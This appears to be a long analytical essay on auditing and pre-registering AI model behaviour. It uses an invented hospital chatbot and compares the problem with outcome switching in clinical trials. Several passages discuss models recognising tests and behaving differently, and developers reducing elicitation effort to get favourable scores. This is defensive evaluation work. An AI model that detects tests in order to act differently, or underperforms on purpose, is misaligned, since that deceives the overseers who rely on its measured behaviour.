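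Luck and colleagues add a margin for pass-or-fail certificates. Suppose the standard allows Tern a failure rate of 5 percent and the margin is one percentage point. The auditor then passes Tern if it fails on at most 6 percent of the sample. With 40,000 questions, the chance of rejecting a model whose true rate is 5 percent or less is below one in a thousand, and so is the chance of passing one whose true rate is above 7 percent. A model whose true rate is between 5 and 7 percent could pass or fail. With a margin of two points, 10,000 questions give the same confidence.

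The auditor doesn't strictly need a mathematical proof that the weights were fixed before the questions arrived. An enclave that hashes the weights before it accepts any questions would establish this with much less computation.

An auditor can normally use the questions only once, because the provider usually sees them during the audit and could train its next model on them. Luck and colleagues conclude that auditors must keep gathering fresh data, hide the questions from the provider even during the audit, or audit continuously on users' data. Fresh data is expensive for a subject like opioid advice, where an expert may have to write each question and decide what a safe answer looks like.

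Drawing the questions late would not have stopped Volkswagen, because its software only had to detect what laboratory tests have in common. The sample also has to come from the population that matters. If an evaluator draws 18,445 single questions in English after Larch commits, they will precisely estimate the 4 percent in the first row of the table, but the hospital's rate will still be 8.6 percent.

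### How close can a test come to real use?

Larch could first make its tests more realistic by using the hospital's system prompt, tools and summaries of patients' histories, and by including long conversations in both languages. If it reported a failure rate for each kind of input, the hospital could weight the rates by its own traffic and calculate the 8.6 percent itself, so Larch wouldn't have to reproduce the hospital's exact mix of inputs. This works only for kinds of input that Larch thought to test, and only if the test inputs of each kind resemble the real ones.

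Larch could check how closely the test conversations resemble real ones by mixing equal numbers of each and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier is right a share *a* of the time on new examples, the total variation distance between the two kinds of conversation is at least 2*a* − 1. At 90 percent accuracy, the distance is at least 0.8, so the tests look very little like real use. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of resemblance, because a better classifier might still tell them apart. The model under test may itself be better at spotting artificial conversations than any classifier Larch trains.

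Tests on real traffic avoid most of this problem. If an evaluator runs a random sample of last month's conversations through the committed model, nothing in the wording of the inputs reveals a test. Patients would have to consent, or the evaluator would have to work in an enclave that keeps the conversations private.

Recorded conversations work better for testing a single reply than a whole exchange. Suppose Larch wants to test a new version of Tern on the conversation in which a patient asks for more opioids in the fortieth message. The first 39 messages include the old version's answers. The new version might have answered differently in the third message, and the patient might then never have asked. Testers also can't let Tern send real prescriptions during a replay, and a simulated pharmacy may again reveal that it's a test.

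The hospital can avoid both difficulties by checking answers that Tern has already given to patients. If it picks the sample at random after the answers have gone out, the model can't recognize which cases will be checked, because they haven't been chosen when it answers. (The portable equipment in California had a similar advantage, since the software was designed to detect a dynamometer.) Reviewing 1,000 answers a month would estimate a failure rate of 8.6 percent to within about 1.7 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to distinguish it from 4 percent. The hospital should decide before the first review what failure rate should lead to action.

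This kind of measurement finds problems only after patients have received the answers, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. It is also poor at finding rare failures. If Tern gives lethal advice once in 100,000 answers, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Tests that target difficult cases are better at finding such failures.

European car regulation is moving toward continuous measurement. Under the rules in the European Parliament's *Type-approval of motor vehicles and engines* (2024), new types of cars and vans have had to carry systems that monitor their exhaust emissions since November 29, 2026. A sensor can measure NOx directly, but judging medical advice takes a clinician or a second model whose judgments a clinician has checked. Reviewing 1,000 answers a month at two minutes each would take a clinician about 33 hours.

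## How well does pre-registration stop outcome switching in clinical trials?

Pre-registration has made outcome switching in clinical trials much easier to detect, but it hasn't made it rare. A similar problem arises when a hospital finds an 8.6 percent failure rate in its first review, because it may be tempted to decide that anything under 10 percent was acceptable all along. Recording the threshold beforehand, where others can see it, makes that harder. Medical researchers have made this kind of commitment on a large scale for more than twenty years, so their record shows how often people keep such commitments and what happens when they don't.

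Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers choose a *primary outcome*, the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, and usually several *secondary outcomes*. They enter these in a public registry, along with the treatments, the planned number of patients and the rules for who can take part, and the registry records the date. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry, opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring that trials be registered before they start to be considered for publication. Thousands of journals now say they follow that rule, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a meta-analysis by the TARG Meta-Research Group.

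Researchers may still change their plans, for instance if patients enroll too slowly, and a change counts as outcome switching only if they don't declare it. Under CONSORT, a reporting guideline that hundreds of journals endorse, they only have to declare and explain in the paper any changes made since the trial began.

In one example from the meta-analysis, researchers testing an ultrasound treatment for tremor registered the severity of complications as their primary outcome and tremor scores as a secondary outcome. In the published paper, the primary outcome was the improvement in patients' hand tremor after three months. Someone who read only the paper would think the trial mainly tested whether the treatment worked, when the researchers had registered it mainly as a test of safety.

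### Why the choice of outcome matters

Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers measure ten independent outcomes, testing each at the usual 5 percent level. The chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 0.40$$

If a trial tests a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, each at the two-sided 5 percent significance level, half of the false positives would show harm. Each outcome therefore has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a false benefit, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. With a single outcome fixed in advance, the chance is 2.5 percent. Researchers who choose their primary outcome after seeing the results can therefore make a useless drug look effective about nine times as often, even if they report every number correctly.

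The figure is somewhat lower in practice because outcomes are rarely independent. A patient who avoids a heart attack, for example, is also more likely to survive. But trials often have more than ten outcomes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) counted nearly 14 planned outcomes per trial in 67 trials from leading journals. Each time point adds another opportunity, because a result absent at six months may appear at nine.

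Researchers can still report other outcomes, but registration lets readers tell which result the trial was designed to test and which one the researchers noticed afterward.

### How often outcomes change

The TARG group combined 89 articles that compared registrations or study protocols with the resulting publications. Seventy of them, covering 6,314 studies, compared primary outcomes. In the table, the first range is the 95 percent confidence interval for the average rate, and the second is the 95 percent prediction interval, where the result of another such article would probably fall.

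| Type of discrepancy | Average share of studies | Range for a new article |
|---|---|---|
| Any primary outcome discrepancy | 29–37% | 10–68% |
| Primary outcome omitted | 6–12% | 1–43% |
| Primary outcome added | 7–11% | 2–34% |
| Primary outcome demoted to secondary | 6–10% | 2–31% |
| Secondary outcome promoted to primary | 4–6% | 1–19% |
| Timing of a measurement changed | 6–16% | 1–62% |
| Any secondary outcome discrepancy | 50–75% | 13–95% |

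The prediction intervals are so wide that "about a third" is a poor guide to any particular field or journal. The group tested whether discipline, publication year or the version of the registry entry explained the variation in primary outcomes, and none clearly did.

These figures also mix disclosed and undisclosed changes, because 57 of the 89 articles didn't report whether the publications had declared them. A declared change is legitimate under CONSORT, so the true rate of outcome switching must be lower, though probably not by much. In the 21 articles that allowed an estimate, only 4 to 19 percent of the studies with a discrepancy disclosed one.

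The group's search ended in December 2019, but newer studies suggest the problem persists. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024), the primary outcomes completely disagreed with the registry in 27 percent of 466 publications and partly disagreed in another 21 percent. Only four publications gave specific reasons. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) found different primary outcomes in 8 of 45 trials and different secondary outcomes in 30. Researchers did better in early COVID-19 trials. According to *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* (2023), they changed the primary outcome in 19 of 87 registry entries and justified 8 of those changes in print.

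### Changes that only old versions reveal

The transfusion study compared each paper with the last version of its registry entry, so it would miss an outcome switch that researchers hid by simply editing the entry to match the paper. Researchers need to be able to update their entries, and ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions, but readers have to look for them.

*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) covers all 1,746 randomized trials that German university medical centers completed between 2009 and 2017, registered in one of two registries and published. The researchers compared each trial's registry entry at the start of the trial, at completion, at publication and at the time of their study. In 23 percent of the trials, the primary outcome in the registry changed after the trial started.

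Researchers changed the registry entry between completion and publication in 9 percent of trials, and after publication in 8 percent. Some of these late edits surely correct honest mistakes, but the researchers may already have known which outcomes had turned out well, so a late entry can't show what they had planned.

Holst and colleagues also read the papers for a random sample of 292 trials. In 161 of them (55 percent), the primary outcome had changed after the trial began. In 41 of those, the paper matched the latest registry entry, and the change was visible only in older versions of the entry. Only 2 of the 161 papers disclosed the change.

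The 55 percent includes minor changes, such as adding detail about how to measure an outcome. Major changes, in which a primary outcome was added, dropped or swapped with a secondary one, affected 23 percent. These cases are also hard to judge. Two reviewers who independently compared papers with registry entries agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because some papers never state which outcome is primary.

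Cancer trials show a similar pattern. Florez, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2023), in *Incidence of Primary End Point Changes*, found that researchers had changed the primary outcome after the trial began in 145 of 755 late-stage trials, and that 102 of the 145 papers didn't disclose the change. Of the 120 changes visible on ClinicalTrials.gov, 63 came after the trial had reportedly finished collecting its main data. The true number of trials with changed outcomes is probably higher than 145, because the team found changes in 32 percent of trials that had published several versions of their protocol, the detailed plan behind a registry entry, but in only 16 percent of trials that had published none.

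### Does switching distort the results?

Showing that outcome switching distorts results is harder than showing that it happens. Outsiders usually can't find out what a dropped outcome would have shown, so they have to compare trials that changed their outcomes with trials that didn't.

In the cancer study, 61 percent of trials with a changed primary outcome were positive, compared with 51 percent of the others. After adjustment for funding and recruitment, the odds of a positive result were 1.86 times as high in the changed trials. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) compared effect sizes instead, in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*. They used odds ratios, where a number below 1 favors the treatment. On average, the odds ratio in trials with a changed outcome was 0.84 times that in the other trials. If a typical unchanged trial had an odds ratio of 0.80, a changed one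 would have about 0.67, making the treatment look more effective.

This second finding is fragile. When Chen and colleagues left out trials with more than two treatment groups, the ratio rose to 0.96, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.11, which includes 1 (no difference). The TARG group's data don't clearly support the suspicion either. Across 405 studies in seven articles, those with a discrepancy were no more likely to contain statistically significant results than those without one. Switching probably inflates some results, as expected from the arithmetic, but the average effect is uncertain. Trials that change their outcomes may also differ from other trials in ways besides switching.

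The most striking evidence that registration helps comes from large heart trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

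Registration is a plausible cause because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that measure their primary outcome, nearly half of the trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

But other things changed at about the same time. Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less room to do better. The agency was directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparisons as an explanation for the drop, because the share of trials using a placebo barely changed, from 60 to 64 percent. They don't claim that registration caused the drop.

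The dates weaken the case further. The paper counts a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, even if patients had already enrolled. It lists 18 of the 25 later trials as first funded before 2000, when the registry opened, so many of them must have been under way by the time they registered. Registration can't have constrained those researchers at the start, though they may have been more careful with outcomes for other reasons, such as closer supervision by the agency.

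### What happened when someone complained

Goldacre and colleagues tested whether journals would correct switched outcomes once someone pointed them out. For six weeks in late 2015, their COMPare project checked every trial published in five leading medical journals, all listed by CONSORT as endorsers. The team compared each paper with its pre-trial protocol or, if that wasn't public, with the registry entry, and sent the journal a short letter for publication about any undeclared difference.

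| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The total of 58 trials (87 percent) reflects a strict standard, since one missing secondary outcome was enough for a letter. Thirteen trials (19 percent) failed to report a primary outcome. The papers also included 365 new outcomes not labeled as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

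The editors' replies help explain why outcome switching persists. The *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol. That comparison took the COMPare team, which had practice, between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were mainly a matter for the people who run the registries. Both journals blamed a lack of space for missing outcomes, though their papers included outcomes that had not been pre-specified.

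The editors of *Annals* made a better argument. They wrote that plans can turn out to be wrong, that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The first point is true, but CONSORT already allows for it, since authors only have to declare the change. The editors preferred to rely on protocols rather than the registry, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial. Protocols were also missing elsewhere. *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) found them for only 217 of 345 late-stage cancer trials in five prominent journals. If the protocol is private, readers have to use the registry or trust the editors.

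The researchers behind the trials also replied, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed their letters in a companion paper. Several thought it was enough to fix the outcomes before *unblinding*, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. This has some merit, because researchers who don't know who got the drug can't choose the outcome that favors it. But many trials aren't blinded, and readers of a blinded trial can't verify what the researchers had seen when they changed the outcome. Declaring the change in the paper would at least let readers know to ask about it.

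Goldacre and colleagues were judging replies to their own criticism, so their reading of the correspondence isn't neutral. Their counts are more reliable, because they published how they coded every outcome and invited the people they had criticized to find mistakes. They acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies.

The letters had little effect. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction for one trial, and *Annals* corrected a statement about data sharing in another. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted.

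### Checking before publication

Peer reviewers could catch a switch before the paper is published, but most don't check the trial registry. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial, and only 34 percent said they had examined the registry. Of those, 89 percent said they mentioned any discrepancy in their review, and 20 percent said they advised the editor against accepting the paper. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones may be lower.

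If reviewers don't check the registry because it takes too long, giving them the registered details should help. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested this in the PRE-REPORT study at 13 medical journals. All the journals began with their usual review process and then switched, in random order, to giving reviewers a sheet with the registration date, the enrollment date and the primary outcome on record when enrollment began. The reviewers didn't know a study was under way.

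The sheet made no detectable difference. Among accepted papers, the published primary outcome matched a clear outcome specified before enrollment in 40 of 105 cases (38 percent) under the usual process and in 27 of 68 (40 percent) with the sheet. The estimated effect, adjusted for differences between journals, was −6 percentage points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −27 to +15, so a modest benefit is still possible.

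The sheet also came too late to help many of the trials. According to the study's conference summary, *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, only 251 of the 419 submitted papers described trials that had registered before enrollment. Reviewers could not fix this problem in the other 168, and the journals accepted 56 of those even though the 2005 rule requires rejecting them. For the 251, the sheet listed what the researchers had registered, but no one was asked to compare it with the paper, and the authors were not required to respond.

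In *Discrepancy review* (2022), a feasibility study by the TARG group, two journals sent 21 manuscripts to extra reviewers whose only task was to compare each manuscript with its registration and list what the authors should fix or disclose. The first version of the procedure covered 18 features of a study and took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial. A shorter version with eight guiding questions took 28 minutes.

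Twelve of the manuscripts were eventually published. Their authors had received 59 comments, of which they fully addressed 31, partly addressed 10 and ignored 17. Three manuscripts accounted for 13 of the ignored comments. These results look more promising than those for the information sheet, but the study had no control group, and only two of the published papers were the main report of a clinical trial. Both still contained an undisclosed difference in a secondary outcome. Reviewers agreed on which discrepancies were important about as often as chance would predict, although they usually resolved their disagreements through discussion. The researchers estimated that a randomized trial would need only 49 manuscripts per arm if the extra review cut primary outcome discrepancies from 33 to 10 percent.

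Software may soon make it less work to compare registrations with published papers. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, describe a free tool that finds the relevant passages in both documents, uses a language model to judge whether they agree, and shows the user the exact quotations behind each verdict. They chose a fixed procedure over an ordinary chatbot partly because companies can change a chatbot's model or system prompt without notice, and two reviewers might then get different answers. They are still evaluating the tool's accuracy. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tested small open models on the narrower task of deciding whether a registered outcome and a reported one are the same. The best single model reached an F1 score of 0.75, and a vote among three reached 0.78, on a measure that combines false alarms and misses and has a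 maximum of 1. With that accuracy, a person still has to check the verdicts, though larger models may do better.

Making tr

ials easier to check removes one excuse for not checking them. But it wouldn't have changed the decisions of the two journals that received COMPare's finished analyses and declined to print any of them.

### Registered reports

In a *registered report*, researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan to a journal before they collect any data. Reviewers assess the plan, and if it is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. After that, they can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval. They may add unplanned analyses to the final paper as exploratory work. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical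 routes to preregistration* (2025).

This deals with two weaknesses of ordinary registration. Researchers have much less reason to switch outcomes, because a disappointing result no longer threatens publication. Reviewers of the final paper are also supposed to compare it with the plan, which the journal already has. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* (2024) notes that deviations are easier to spot this way than with a separate registration.

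*Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024) cites one study in which 56 percent of registered reports failed to support their main hypothesis, compared with 4 percent of standard articles. In another study it cites, 60 percent of registered reports had null results, about five times the usual rate.

That comparison overstates the format's effect on outcome switching, because a promise to publish also removes the bias that arises when journals reject null results or researchers never submit them. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they already doubt. Most of the evidence comes from outside clinical trials, and nobody has assigned studies to the format at random. Still, it would be surprising if selection explained all of a 50-percentage-point gap.

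The format can also delay a drug trial, since the researchers must wait for a journal's decision before they enroll anyone. But a funder or regulator could approve the plan instead. They already review many trials before they start, and could later insist on seeing results for the outcomes they approved.

### What a registration needs to be effective

To prevent outcome switching, a trial must be registered before its results exist, but many trials register late. Taylor and Gorman (2022), in *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials*, report that in earlier studies, between one-third and two-thirds of registered trials had registered after they started. Chen and colleagues found 559 publications suitable for analysis, but 92 of the trials had registered only after completion. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*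 (2026), a review of exercise after knee replacement, found that only 13 of 94 trials had registered in advance, and 4 of those 13 reported a single primary outcome unchanged from the registry.

The registration also has to be specific enough for readers to tell whether the reported outcome matches it. Chen and colleagues excluded another 74 trials because the registry gave no clear primary outcome. Cummins and colleagues give an invented example of a diabetes trial whose registered outcome is the change in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, from the start to week 24. The paper instead reports the share of patients whose HbA1c was below 7 percent at week 24. The switch is obvious because the registration specifies the measurement, the time point and how to summarize the results. If the registered outcome had been only "blood sugar control", both results would have fit.

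Researchers sometimes have good reasons to edit a registry entry, so the registry needs to keep every version and make the one from the start of enrollment easy to find. Holst and colleagues suggest that registries mark trials whose registered outcomes have changed substantially. Readers would then see the warning without searching through old versions.

Someone must also be responsible for comparing the reported outcomes with the registered ones, which is where medicine has been weakest. Editors left the job to reviewers and readers, most reviewers didn't do it, and readers who did had trouble getting their findings published. Having a designated person spend half an hour on this check seems reasonable for a trial that took years, although the evidence that it works is still preliminary.

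Finally, discrepancies should have consequences. The 2005 rule got researchers to register trials because journals threatened to reject unregistered ones, but journals set no comparable penalty for departing from the registration afterward. The penalty needn't be severe. An editor could hold a paper until its authors either report the registered outcome or explain in the text why they changed it. Without a step like this, as the TARG group warns, a registration policy can do harm by giving readers the false impression that the researchers kept to their plan.

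## How would a developer pre-register a model's behavior?

A developer would need to register both its plan for testing the model and the behavior it promises once people are using it. The plan covers the tests, how hard the testers will try to make the model fail, the score that counts as a pass, and the results that would change the developer's conclusion. With a public plan, readers would have noticed that Larch reported Tern's average and left out opioids. But a developer can follow its plan exactly and still release a model that does worse with patients than in the tests. A promise about use therefore needs its own entry that names a behavior, a maximum failure rate and the people who will measure it.

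### The evaluation plan

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It requires a developer to state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. This wording is weak because a developer that truthfully reports not having registered anything appears to receive full credit.

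The paper's sample answer is stricter. Before testing, an imaginary developer tells the British and American government AI institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One is that the model improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that hired attackers get past its safeguards at least 40 percent of the time.

The plan also has to specify the amount of *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. In an invented example from the same paper, a model scores 47.3 percent under standard conditions and 63.7 percent when the testers add supporting software, allow longer answers and keep the best of five attempts. A developer that had set its danger threshold at 55 percent could get a score above or below it by choosing the conditions afterward. Because a low score is good news in this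 kind of test, the developer would be tempted to put less effort into elicitation.

Tests of a model's refusals have a similar weakness. If each attempt to get dangerous advice out of Tern has a 2 percent chance of working, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is 64 percent. Larch could truthfully report either number. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance.

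Ensuring that registration comes before testing is harder than in a clinical trial, because anyone who has the model can run the tests privately first. A related problem arises when researchers use language models to label data, since they can reword the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. To guard against this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers register the whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterward, which they can't have tried.

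The researchers followed their own advice and, on March 25, 2026, registered 11 combinations of prompts and settings, along with rules for which future models would count. The first to qualify, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. The experiment used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, the model judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. In the other, it judged whether people had eaten less on the second of two ordinary days. Seven combinations had produced a false finding on the last model released before registration, and six of those seven produced none on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, 49 of 67 false findings disappeared with the next model.

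Chance could explain why many of the false findings vanished on a new model. In the food task, a false finding meant that at least 53 of 100 answers favored the second day. Coin flips would reach 53 about 31 percent of the time, so about 69 percent of lucky results would vanish on any fresh run, close to the 73 percent that vanished in the study. Registration is meant to filter out lucky results, so the method still works, but the experiment is weak evidence that a misleading prompt stops working on a new model.

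Larch could register its plan while Tern is still in training. Doing so would protect Larch less than it protected these researchers, who had no influence over the next model. Larch decides what Tern learns and could train it on the registered questions, so the plan can be public but the questions should stay secret.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) shows how to keep a plan from changing unnoticed. Zhang asked three models to work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, such as one where force produces speed instead of acceleration. Before collecting data, Zhang put each world's prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts into a file, recorded its SHA-256 hash, and tagged that version in git, a program that tracks changes to files. An automatic check recomputes the hash at every change and blocks unannounced edits. If a criterion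 turns out to be flawed, Zhang creates a new version with its own hash and flags the deviation in the results.

This guards well against careless changes but less well against a dishonest author, because whoever controls a git repository can rewrite its history. Larch should also send the hash to a transparency log that someone else runs, which takes a few seconds.

Thomas and colleagues offer a template for registering experiments on language models. A version for Tern might look like this:

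| Part of the plan | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The first snapshot to finish training after registration, identified by its hash |
| Questions | 1,500 in each of five drug categories, in English and Portuguese, including long conversations |
| Conditions | The hospital's system prompt and filters switched on, temperature as in service |
| Effort | 50 attempts per question, using attack methods that Larch has filed with the auditor |
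| Grading | A named version of the grading model, with clinicians deciding disputed cases |
| Unusable answers | One rerun, then count as a failure |
| Pass rule | Safe under all 50 attempts on at least 95 percent of questions in every category |
| If Tern fails | Larch delays the release and publishes all five figures |

The entry on unusable answers differs from the template's example, in which the researchers drop an answer that is unusable twice. Dropping such answers is reasonable when labeling food diaries, but in a safety test it would let a developer discard inconvenient answers as technical errors.

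### Specifications that already exist

Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* counts only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published documents describing how their models should behave. These documents could serve as the basis for registered promises, though the companies didn't write them for that purpose.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target, usually set zero to three months ahead, and not a claim that OpenAI's models already comply. The Spec separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. It also contains a few commitments about the company's own conduct, such as never using hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity.

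On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimization and honesty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company also retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

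The revision may be better guidance for a capable model, but it probably leaves outsiders with fewer rules they can check mechanically. Style rules, for example, are often easy to grade. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in practice. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A registered promise needs to cover the difficult cases because those are the ones people will argue about later.

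Anthropic's constitution sounds less like a test plan. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's description of it as "the foundational document that both expresses and shapes who Claude is". *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, an essay by an OpenAI author, compares it to a letter in which Anthropic offers Claude wisdom and advice.

Even so, much of both documents is testable. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 rules from 11 documents and asked three language models whether an AI system could obey or break each rule in a single response or tool call. For the two companies' documents, 68 percent of the rules passed, compared with 25 percent for financial conduct regulations, which mostly bind firms. A human expert who checked a small sample thought the models had rejected too many of the companies' rules, and correcting for this raises the figure to 82 percent. (These were earlier versions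 of OpenAI's document, from before the October revision.)

### How well models follow them

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own developers' documents, and a model from the same developer judged the responses. Anthropic's model complied in 82 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent. The researchers chose prompts that would produce a range of good and bad responses, so these figures don't estimate how often the models break the rules in ordinary use.

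OpenAI later published its own tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. In one, a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, a user asks for three, and the response complies only if it contains exactly one. Compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they haven't weighted the prompts by importance or by how often such situations occur. The tests also average fewer than three prompts per clause, which is too few to support a promise about any single clause.

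Rhodes and Singer separately tested mandatory rules, which contain words such as "must", using four prompts of increasing pressure for each rule. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's mandatory rules on 58 of 160 prompts (36 percent). Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of Anthropic's on 88 prompts, and a Claude Sonnet model broke them on 3 of 87. The comparison puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage because OpenAI wrote the version of the Spec used in the test sixteen months after the model's snapshot. The newer GPT-5.5 did better, breaking mandatory rules on about 32 percent of a smaller set of prompts.

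The choice of judge greatly affected the measured violation rate. When Rhodes and Singer had three models from different companies grade the same stored responses, GPT-4o's rate was 22.5, 35.0 or 42.5 percent, though the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. If OpenAI had promised a rate of at most 30 percent without naming a judge, it could have claimed success, and critics could have accused it of failure, from the same responses.

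A judge can also apply a rule too literally. One clause in OpenAI's 2025 Spec told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked models down for explaining how to do CPR, although CPR is how to prevent the harm. Guo and Wolfe reduce such errors by giving the judge a short rubric for each prompt. They check the rubric against sample responses that people have labeled as compliant or not. Larch could register its rubrics and labeled samples with the rule.

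### A promised failure rate

Chan suggests that developers set target levels of adherence and publish results from actual use. To hold a developer to a target, outsiders need a number and a rule for deciding when the developer has missed it.

Suppose Larch wants to promise that Tern will almost never tell a patient to exceed the prescribed dose. Its testers run 3,000 conversations and find no violations. The true rate *p* could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence, Larch solves

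$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.000998$$

The tests therefore support a claim of at most 0.1 percent, or one conversation in a thousand. (By the same calculation, Haiku's clean record on 88 prompts is compatible with a violation rate of up to 3.3 percent.)

Larch registers the 0.1 percent, and the hospital agrees to check it on a random sample of 10,000 real conversations. At the promised rate, the sample should contain about 10 violations. Some samples will contain more by chance, so the registered rule is to raise an alarm at 18. The number of violations *X* closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 10,000*p*, which gives

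$$\Pr(X\ge 18)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{17}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

| True violation rate | Expected violations | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (as promised) | 10 | 1.4% |
| 0.15% | 15 | 25% |
| 0.20% | 20 | 70% |
| 0.30% | 30 | 99% |

Setting the alarm at 16 would catch more violations of the promise but would raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 5 percent. Even with a threshold of 18, monthly checks by the hospital would have about a 16 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. The registration should therefore require a second sample before anyone accuses Larch of breaking its promise, because the chance of two false alarms in a row is about 1 in 5,000.

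The alarm checks whether Tern's violation rate exceeds the developer's promised limit, so it can miss a change in the model that keeps the rate within that limit. If Tern's real rate at release was 0.01 percent, the rate could triple and the hospital would still expect only three violations in its sample.

These figures assume that someone other than Larch picks the conversations at random, after they have ended, from everything Tern handled. They also assume violations occur independently. One patient who has the same bad exchange a dozen times could nearly trigger the alarm alone, so the hospital should sample at most one conversation per patient. If the 3,000 test conversations don't resemble what patients write, an alarm may mean the tests were poor and not that the model changed, though it would benefit patients in either case.

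Grading errors can easily ruin the calculation. If the grader wrongly flags one safe conversation in a thousand, the expected count at the promised rate doubles to 20, and Larch would face an alarm 70 percent of the time even if the promised rate is accurate. Clinicians can remove these false flags by reading every flagged conversation, which is manageable if the grader flags 1 percent of the sample, or 100 conversations.

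Missed violations are harder to correct. If the grader misses half of them, a rate that has tripled to 0.3 percent looks like 0.15 percent, and the chance of detecting the increase falls from 99 to 25 percent. The hospital can estimate the miss rate by planting known violations among the conversations and counting how many the grader finds. The planted violations should come from the hospital's own field, because Zhang found that model judges that were reliable for one invented world were not necessarily reliable for another.

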